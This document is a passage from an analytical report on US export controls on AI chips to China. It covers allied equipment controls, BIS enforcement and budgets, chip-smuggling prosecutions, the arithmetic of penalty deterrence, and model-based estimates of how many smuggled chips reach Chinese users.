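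Malaysia went further in July 2025 by requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Its trade ministry said companies must give at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that an unlisted item will be misused. This gave Malaysian officials a domestic law to apply when they looked for illegal re-exports, as they were doing in the Megaspeed affair in November 2026. The permit applies to chips that leave or pass through the country, so it doesn't stop a data center in Johor from renting its chips to a customer in Shenzhen.

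In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 parties, including Huawei and SMIC, to its own list of restricted recipients of strategic goods, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. The United States had listed Huawei six years earlier, but the Taiwanese rule makes suppliers in Taiwan answerable to local prosecutors as well as to BIS. Like the Entity List, however, it does not cover unlisted intermediaries such as those Huawei used to get chips from TSMC.

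BIS says that new trade agreements commit several countries to align their controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement, but it reports no inspections or prosecutions resulting from these commitments.

#### Chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands

The American controls on chipmaking equipment began on 7 October 2022. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect 289 days later, on 23 July 2023, and the first Dutch controls took effect after 329 days, on 1 September 2023. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers could often buy from Japanese or Dutch companies what American companies could no longer sell them.

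The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Netherlands had long withheld ASML's best model from China, and its 2023 rule covered the next tier but left out two older machines, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States claimed authority over some sales of these two machines from November 2023. The Dutch government did not require its own licences for them until 7 September 2024, almost ten months later.

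The rules also differ in scope. The United States also restricts how Americans may support advanced chip factories in China, including by servicing machines, and applies many of its controls to named companies. The Japanese and Dutch rules are mainly lists of equipment. BIS's annual report describes the remaining differences with allies over equipment and components as a particular concern.

This mismatch affects how many AI chips China can make for itself over a period of years. It does not supply Chinese data centers with Nvidia chips, and better inspections in Southeast Asia would not reduce it.

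### More enforcement, less guidance

Some observers question whether a shortage of agents is BIS's main problem. Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap*, published by CSIS on 9 November, that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. Two months earlier, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* observed that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the fiscal 2027 budget request as almost entirely for enforcement rather than licensing support.

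The argument is that companies trying to obey rules they may not understand learn from BIS's seminars, published guidance and answers to questions. If BIS provides less of this help while fines grow, these companies will either make expensive mistakes or turn down lawful business. Smugglers are unaffected because they don't use the help. The Bosch case supports part of this argument. BIS found that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule, and the company reported its own violation. Clearer guidance might have prevented the violation, but more agents probably wouldn't have.

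Lawyers outside CSIS also report less contact with BIS. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) says that BIS used to keep open lines of communication with industry and that many of its activities have since paused or slowed. But official figures show that BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion among exporters, and confusion seems at least as likely given the uncertainty over the AI Diffusion Rule that year.

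Kessler argues that companies used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that weak penalties gave them no reason to change. This is true of some large firms, and guidance would not have deterred a company that had decided to take the risk. Weak penalties may explain violations at some companies and a lack of guidance at others. Enforcement and guidance compete mainly for money, though guidance costs much less than agents. The fiscal 2027 request heavily favors enforcement, with $179 million more for it and $11.7 million more for the licensing unit's engineers and technical experts.

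### What money and staff can show

Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). BIS had made a similar case a year earlier, saying that each special agent had generated over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012.

A few very large cases produce that average. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE accounts for $1.19 billion of the penalties and the disk-drive maker Seagate for $300 million. In the most recent year the budget document covers, BIS reported about $6.5 million in civil penalties and $5 million in criminal fines, or roughly $77,000 for each of 150 agents. Fines are a bad way to judge agents. An agent who persuades a freight company to stop a shipment of servers brings in no money, even though stopping such shipments is the purpose of the controls. A large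 fine usually means that the goods reached the wrong buyer years ago.

BIS's budget and headcount limit what it can do. With 12 officers abroad, it could not have watched every data center in Southeast Asia, however well it was run. But these figures are not evidence that BIS would use a larger staff well. It did not need more agents to publish the roughly 100 Entity List names that the committee had reportedly approved, or to list Megaspeed sooner.

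Inspections could show much more about the results of enforcement if BIS chose some of them at random and published what it found. Officers now go where they suspect trouble, so even a published failure rate would not represent exports as a whole. Suppose BIS drew 300 deliveries of AI servers at random from exporters' records and found every server in place. If 1 percent of deliveries had gone missing, the chance of 300 clean checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. BIS could then be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1 percent, with about a sixth as many checks as it made in fiscal 2025. The sample would miss servers that never appeared in an exporter's records, and host governments would have to let the officers in.

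## What prosecutions and penalties show

Without random inspections, criminal cases provide the most detailed public evidence of chip smuggling, because prosecutors have to describe particular shipments, payments and people. In their November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They didn't name the investigations, but the six cases below had 17 defendants in total at that date, counting both Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner.

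### The main smuggling cases

| Case | Charges announced | Alleged conduct | Alleged value | Chips | Route | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Nvidia AI chips | Singapore, Malaysia | Two arrests |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | September 2023 to November 2025 | $3.9 million received from China | 400 A100s; attempts with H100s and H200s | Malaysia, Thailand | Four arrests |
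| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | H100, H200 | Singapore, Hong Kong | Guilty pleas from one man and his company; two other arrests |
| Super Micro servers | March 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion in purchases | B200, H100, H200 | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two fugitives |
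| Thailand server orders | March 2026 | From May 2023 | $170 million in attempted orders | Nvidia AI chips | Thailand | Charges against three people |
| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million | A100, H100, RTX graphics cards | Malaysia, Singapore | One arrest |

The table describes allegations, except where someone has pleaded guilty. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global admitted smuggling, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty a year later to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*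 (2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added an eighteenth defendant, Shuwei Shao. They allege he used his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant.

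The alleged values add up to a little over $3 billion, of which the Super Micro case accounts for about $2.5 billion. But that $2.5 billion is the price of all the servers that one Southeast Asian company bought from the manufacturer at the defendants' direction. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives a value for only one group of diverted shipments, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 12,750 chips. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" were diverted over the whole scheme, so the total value diverted could be much closer to $2.5 billion.

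The Earthmade case offers a check on that price. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million. That is about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held eight.

Most of the schemes allegedly relied on false paperwork about the goods or their buyer, and on shipping the goods through a third country. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants also filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to mislead the manufacturer's auditors, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. An official who only counted machines could have concluded that all the servers were there. A reliable end-use check therefore has to confirm that the servers are genuine and working, which takes more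 time and technical skill than counting them.

The Thailand case may not have involved diverted chips. The defendants tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, according to The Daily Signal. Nvidia said the buyers failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. If so, Nvidia's screening worked, although the Super Micro case suggests screening is much weaker when people inside the supplier help the buyer.

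### How long charges took

Charges came between about ten months and almost four years after the first known shipment:

| Case | Starting point | Charges | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hsu) | 25 November 2024: first shipment | By 10 October 2025 | At most 319 days |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024: first exports | 13 November 2025 | 12 to 13 months |
| Super Micro servers | 2024: first purchases | 19 March 2026 | 15 to 27 months |
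| ALX Solutions | October 2022: first exports | 1 August 2025 | 33 to 34 months |
| Thailand server orders | May 2023: plot begins | 25 March 2026 | About 34 months |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023: scheme begins | 29 September 2026 | 33 to 45 months |

The starting points are only roughly comparable. The Super Micro servers may have left for China some time after the first purchases, and the first shipment that prosecutors dated approximately came less than 11 months before the charges. But China Economic Review dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, which would make the delay about 29 months. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) dates the start to around 2024.

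In the two fastest cases, officials interrupted shipments while the schemes were still running. Commerce agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta 91 days after the first shipment, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. In the Florida case, law enforcement disrupted two of the four alleged exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). As Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues point out in *5G CATS* (2026), investigators in the slower ALX and Earthmade cases had to reconstruct events from shipping and payment records.

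Even after an early seizure in Atlanta, Hsu and others kept exporting chips, or trying to, for about three months. Across Operation Gatekeeper, the authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that had been Hsu's chips, it would be less than a third of the $160 million in chips that he and others exported or tried to export. A chip that reached China in October 2022 could have been running for almost three years before the ALX arrests.

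These figures probably understate the usual delay, because the table leaves out schemes that have not yet led to charges. A scheme that began in 2023 and leads to an indictment in 2028 would have a longer delay than any of the six listed.

BIS wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). None of the six cases could have reached the five-year limit, because the controls on AI chips began only in October 2022. The oldest violations will start to pass it in October 2027. An extension would let prosecutors pursue more of the slow cases, though it might reduce the pressure to finish them.

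### Three companies and the rules they broke

The largest penalties have gone to established companies that supplied listed customers, and none of the three main settlements involved AI chips.

Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay about $140 million. This consisted of a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Cadence had supplied Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was.

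Cadence's legal team eventually noticed the connection and worked to end the relationship, but the company still exported to another entity associated with the university. BIS treated those exports as a breach of General Prohibition 10, which forbids a company to deal in an item when it knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty in the criminal case. The conduct dated from 2015 to 2020, so the penalty came ten years after the earliest violations.

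Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million. After BIS listed a Chinese customer, the companies moved the assembly and testing of some partly American-made equipment to South Korea to avoid losing business. Their compliance staff then applied the wrong legal test, asking whether the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the goods. Customs officials often use that test to decide where an import comes from, but it does not appear in the EAR.

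The mistake mattered because foreign-made goods, unlike American ones, can fall outside the EAR under the "de minimis" rules if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of their value. The staff treated the equipment as Korean and applied those rules, but BIS considered it American, so the companies needed a licence to send it to the listed customer. BIS imposed the maximum penalty of twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of about $126 million. The mistake also let the companies keep a customer they would otherwise have lost.

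Bosch incurred a penalty of about $36 million because it overlooked the 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule. Its German subsidiaries made the sensors and software in plants whose major components included equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology or software. This brought the products under US law once Bosch knew that Huawei would receive them. Checking the sensors only for American parts would not have shown that the rule applied.

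All three cases involved businesses with property, staff and customers to lose, so American officials had leverage over them. The cases are evidence that BIS can punish large companies, but they provide little evidence about whether it can stop a broker who sets up a company to ship servers to China.

### When a fine deters

Some simple arithmetic shows when a company could rationally treat a fine as a cost of doing business, as Kessler says companies used to do. BIS can fine a company about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a seller makes an illegal sale of value V and keeps a share m of it as profit. If p is the chance of being caught and paying the maximum fine, the seller expects to gain mV and to lose p × 2V. The fine deters only if the expected loss is greater:

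p × 2V > mV, so p > m/2

A seller with a 10 percent profit on a $10 million sale gains $1 million and risks a $20 million fine. The fine deters if the chance of paying it is more than 5 percent. BIS often settles for less than the maximum, and the required chance then rises:

| Profit as a share of the sale | Chance needed with a fine of twice the sale | Chance needed with a fine of half the sale |
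|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| 30 percent | 15 percent | 60 percent |
| 60 percent | 30 percent | 120 percent, so no deterrence |

The maximum fine should strongly deter a server maker with thin margins, but have less effect on a smuggler who can charge Chinese customers a large premium. The smuggler may also be unable to pay, since a front company with $1 million in the bank can lose only $1 million, whatever the legal maximum.

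Delay also weakens fines. For a company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a fine paid three years after the sale is worth about 75 percent of its face value, so the chance of a fine needed to deter the sale rises from 5 percent to about 6.7 percent. If the government also takes back the profit, the required chance falls, but only slightly when profit margins are low.

David Peters, who leads enforcement at BIS, has asked Congress to raise the flat limit on penalties from $374,000 towards the $1.2 million that applies to arms exports. This would make little difference to large sales of AI servers, because penalties can already reach twice the value of a sale, which would be $15.2 million for the 27 servers in the Earthmade case. The higher flat limit would matter only for sales below $600,000, such as small batches of chips or components.

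A smuggler's overall risk of being caught also grows with each shipment. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that ALX Solutions made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure across all 21 would be 1 − 0.95^21, or about 66 percent. But this growing risk matters mainly to people who plan to continue for a long time, and shipments made before the scheme is exposed will already have arrived.

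#### Prison, lost business and sellers abroad

Prison changes the calculation because the person who arranged the sale can't pass the sentence on to shareholders. Each violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a broker would earn $1 million from a scheme but would give up $10 million to avoid prison. A chance of conviction above 10 percent would deter that broker. However, the maximum sentence does not grow with the value of the sale, as the fine does. If the same broker stood to earn $20 million, prison alone would not deter them even if conviction were certain.

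BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which could cost a large exporter more than the fine. Suppose a server maker earns $50 million on a $500 million illegal sale and risks a $1 billion fine. If a ban would cost it another $1 billion in profit from lawful business, the chance of being caught needed to deter the sale falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The threat has to be believable, and the government may hesitate to cripple a major American manufacturer. BIS cut off the Chinese company ZTE from American goods in 2018 but lifted the ban about three months later after a new settlement. Someone who formed a company only to smuggle loses little from a ban and can try again under another name.

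Shareholder lawsuits can also hurt listed companies, even those that prosecutors never charge. Six days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, shareholders brought a class action claiming that the company had misled them about its sales to China and the weakness of its compliance programme.

These penalties have little effect on sellers whom American officials can't reach. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a Taiwanese sales manager in the Super Micro case, and Shao, a Chinese citizen, are both still fugitives, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Suppose the United States could collect a fine from only one in ten of the foreign sellers it identified. The fine would then deter a seller making a 30 percent profit only if the chance of being identified were 150 percent, which is impossible. Stopping the supply, restricting these sellers' companies or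 persuading another government to prosecute is more useful. American suppliers and their employees are easier to deter. Five of the six cases include at least one defendant who lived in the United States or ran a business there, and the Thailand case includes two American citizens.

### Whether record enforcement means less smuggling

The joint statement in November 2026 described an "extremely strong track record" and an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. The two departments did not explain how they calculated the increase, and it can't be a comparison of total penalties. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in April 2023, under Biden. Eighteen times that one fine would be $5.4 billion, while BIS's share of the three settlements above is:

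$95 million + $252 million + $36 million = $383 million

This is about $209 million a year over the 22 months to November 2026, compared with $75 million a year for Seagate's fine spread over Biden's four years. On these large cases alone, annual penalties have nearly tripled. The departments could have found an eighteen-fold increase by comparing a recent year with a quiet one, but a single large settlement can greatly change such a ratio.

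The count of six investigations and 17 defendants appears to be accurate, but it doesn't show whether policing has improved. The number of cases depends on both the amount of smuggling and the share that investigators catch:

10 schemes × 60 percent caught = 6 cases

200 schemes × 3 percent caught = 6 cases

An increase in cases could therefore mean that investigators are catching a larger share of smugglers, or that more people are smuggling. It could also reflect how long cases take. The controls began in October 2022, and half of these cases took about three years or more to produce charges, so a wave of indictments in 2025 and 2026 was likely whoever was president, even if smuggling and policing had both stayed the same. Investigators who began work under Biden, as they did on Megaspeed, may deserve some of the credit.

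The detected schemes are also skewed towards those that are easier to notice. ALX's founders set up the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold. It took payments from companies that were not the listed recipients, and it failed an end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster. Janford Realtor was supposedly an estate agency. Investigators are more likely to notice schemes like these than one run by an established data centre company with a plausible reason to buy servers.

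The cases also overrepresent schemes with American connections. In each, someone bought or tried to buy chips or servers from a supplier in the United States, which gave prosecutors witnesses, records and jurisdiction. A scheme in which a distributor in Asia bought servers assembled in Taiwan and sent them to China, without involving anyone in the United States, would be less likely to appear in an American court.

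Past cases influence where officials look next. Singapore and Malaysia each appear in three of the six cases, so inspectors have good reason to concentrate on them, and will then find more cases there. None of the named routes passes through Brazil or Indonesia, although BIS included both in its November 2026 restrictions because of their diversion risk. This may mean that little smuggling goes through them or that investigators have not looked as hard there.

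Multiplying the size of the average prosecuted case by a guessed number of undetected schemes would give a meaningless total. Large schemes are easier to detect because they involve more people and shipments, and prosecutors have more reason to pursue them, so the undetected ones could be much smaller on average. But a large scheme run by careful people through a real data center business could also escape notice, so the prosecuted cases don't put an upper limit on the size of undetected schemes.

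The link between Megaspeed and the Super Micro defendants is limited evidence of how many large networks exist. If independent investigations keep leading to the same people, there may be few other networks of that size. But these investigations may not have been independent. Commerce was already examining Megaspeed's purchases, and its agents could have followed those records to the server suppliers. In that case, the overlap would be weak evidence of how many other networks exist.

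## Estimates of how many chips reach Chinese users

Researchers can't extrapolate a national total from the prosecuted cases, so they have built probability models that put a range on each unknown. Smuggling is only one route. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centers, Huawei had chips made at a foreign factory, and Nvidia lawfully sells some chips to China.

A B200 does far more arithmetic than an H20, so comparing the routes requires a common unit, and researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. An H200 counts as one, since it has the same processor with more memory, and an H20 counts as about 0.15. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory speed, so it understates how useful an H20 is for answering users' questions.

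### Smuggled chips

#### Counting vendors and fronts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, modelled how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives its median estimate as about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the totals vary.

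They modelled two ways of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. Press reports in July 2024 put the number of vendors advertising online at about 70. CNAS allowed for roughly half or double that, giving 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month (204 to 12,000 a year). Taking the geometric middle of each range, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, gives:

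Vendors: √(38 × 150) = about 75

Chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) = about 1,565

75 × 1,565 = about 117,000 chips

In the other scenario, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, buy directly from server makers, and send part of the order on to China. CNAS assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. The middle values give about 63,000 diverted chips a year.

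CNAS put a 75 percent chance on the vendors being the only major pathway, 20 percent on both pathways operating, and 5 percent on its whole framework being wrong. Because the vendor-only scenario has the most weight, the overall median of 140,000 chips is not far above that scenario's median of 117,000.

The estimate depends most on the number of chips per vendor, which varies 59-fold, while the number of vendors varies only fourfold. With 75 vendors, the total could range from about 15,000 to 900,000 chips. The low figure uses the average CNAS calculated from press reports, about 200 chips per vendor per year. CNAS set the upper limit much higher because some reports described monthly orders in the hundreds and single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. The median estimate therefore depends on a judgment that typical vendors sold several times more than the average in those reports. That may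 well be right, since vendors have reason to hide large sales, but CNAS also says it concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

#### Working from both ends of the trade

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a larger and more recent estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in total through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the flow twice, once from chips leaving lawful supply chains and once from chips on sale in China, and combined the results.

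Epoch listed the public allegations of diversion, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro account for 141,000 H100-equivalents and those involving Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch's Super Micro figure implies about 80,000 chips. That is more than the 62,500 that $2.5 billion would buy at $40,000 each, because Epoch assumed a lower price.

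Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, so Epoch assumed that between zero and 50,000 were diverted. For Super Micro, it assumed that at least half of the servers reached China.

A rough version of Epoch's calculation, using the middle of each range, goes as follows:

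Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = about 55,000

All other cases: about 30,000

Total: 191,000 × 0.8, to allow for inaccurate reports = about 153,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25, the share of smuggling that Epoch thinks has come to light = about 610,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for diversion, with a full range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters have found. The same calculation gives 1.5 million if they have found only 10 percent and 190,000 if they have found 80 percent, which covers nearly the full range.

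Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), reasoning that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments too. The analogy is reasonable, but applying one rate to every scheme is questionable. Dividing by 0.25 assumes that for every Super Micro there are, in effect, three more that nobody has found. If the two giant cases are the only ones of their size, and the 25 percent rate applies only to the rest, the total is much smaller:

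(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 ÷ 0.25) × 0.8 = about 225,000

That is below the bottom of Epoch's combined range. The greater visibility of large schemes favours the lower figure.

For its resale estimate, Epoch used the CNAS method with the same vendor numbers for 2024, a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors for 2025, and a higher ceiling on sales during the months when the United States blocked the H20. It then raised the result, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors or brokers whom reporters could find. The median is about 700,000. Because Epoch took its main inputs from CNAS, their similar results only weakly confirm each other.

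Epoch averaged the simulated totals from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme value on one side is usually paired with an ordinary value on the other. The narrower range is justified if the errors on the two sides are unrelated. But both sides rely on some of the same press investigations and include a few of the same chips, so the true range is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

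An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS work to 2025. Epoch compares the results in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

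The medians don't add up across the columns because the distributions are skewed. The models' estimates for 2025 are closer in number of chips (216,000 and 280,000) than in computing power, because Epoch thinks about half of the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwell chips, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

#### A billion dollars in three months

The best-known press estimate is from the Financial Times, which put smuggled sales at more than $1 billion in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Sellers were openly advertising restricted chips on Chinese social media.

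Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or some $42,000 each, and assumes that 55 percent were B200s. Its totals imply that a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s:

B200s: 24,000 × 0.55 × 2.5 = 33,000

Other chips: 24,000 × 0.45 × 1 = 10,800

Total: about 44,000 H100-equivalents

The computing power of 24,000 chips depends heavily on the mix of models. It would be 24,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H100s and 60,000 if they were all B200s.

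At this rate, smugglers would have moved about 176,000 H100-equivalents in a year, little more than a third of Epoch's median for 2025. The rest of Epoch's figure is sales that reporters didn't see. Some of the chips behind the $1 billion may have been in the Super Micro servers in the later indictment, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

#### Nvidia's position

Nvidia claimed in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. That general claim became untenable in October, when Hsu pleaded guilty. Nvidia has better shipping records than any outside researcher, but it sells largely through server makers and distributors and may not know where a server ends up. It also has a commercial reason to play down diversion, because diversion invites tighter controls.

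Nvidia's inspections are useful but not conclusive. Epoch quotes a press account of a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. If anyone did this at a site Nvidia catalogued, a count of the machines there would miss some diverted chips.

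### Trade records, listings and procurement notices

Customs records provide a check that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $40,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 80,000 chips. The comparison makes sense because reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to deceive Chinese customs even if the exporter lied to Malaysian officials.

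The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next, so a Malaysian-made server that passes through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may contain no controlled chips. However, the gap also excludes any chips that smugglers hide from both sets of records by labelling them as something else. CNAS cites sellers who labelled them as tea and toys.

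A rise in imports to a suspected transit country is weaker evidence. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The chips may have been going on to China, as some observers suspected, but Malaysia was also building data centers quickly, and buyers had reason to hurry before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule in May. The trade figures also vary by source. TrendForce gives Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 as $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware, citing the same Taiwanese agency, gives $1.87 billion.

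Researchers can also look for individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 335 chips at $40,000 each. This is a tiny fraction of any modelled total, but C4ADS could count only shipments whose records named the chips.

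Resale listings give a much larger number on much weaker evidence. CNAS found 57 Chinese listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards at the end of 2024. Sellers who mentioned their stock had on average about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = about 98,000 chips

Only some sellers on one of the three sites gave this information, and CNAS itself calls it unreliable. A seller can advertise chips that don't exist, and several sellers can advertise the same batch, each hoping to find a buyer first. But large buyers usually negotiate privately, so their purchases may never appear in a listing.

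Prices can indicate whether supply is tight, but not how many chips arrive. In 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and took only weeks to deliver, according to press reports collected by CNAS. That suggests smugglers could meet much of the demand. The mainland price quoted for an eight-chip server roughly tripled in the year to late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). Tighter enforcement could have caused the increase, but so could rising demand for AI computing.

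#### What military buyers' notices add

Chinese public institutions publish notices of what they buy, and researchers search these for restricted chips. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Suppliers without recognized credentials bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars. A 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that China's military and state-owned defence companies were also buying American-designed chips.

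Fifty-six chips are very few compared with the models' totals, but they matter if the controls are meant to keep advanced chips away from military research. The notices probably greatly understate such purchases, because the most sensitive institutions have good reason not to publish what they buy.

A notice can also suggest a violation where none occurred. It may record a contract that the supplier never fulfilled, and a university with defence ties may want the chips for civilian research. Some buyers have also been able to get H200s legally since January 2026. A Chinese university listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each in a notice on 21 October 2026, but nobody can tell whether they were smuggled without the seller's licence records.

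### Chips rented in other countries

Remote access does not appear in Chinese customs records because the chips stay abroad. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data and used Nvidia servers there to build AI models. They planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report.

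The arrangements behind the trip show how such rentals worked before November 2026. The Chinese company had rented from the same data center through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reported that when Singapore began tightening its controls, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register a local business instead. If the operator owned the chips and had no Chinese parent, the headquarters test did not apply to its purchase, and the rental was probably lawful. Moonshot's alleged use of servers in Thailand may have been similar. The 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites could also have served Chinese customers without any chip entering China.

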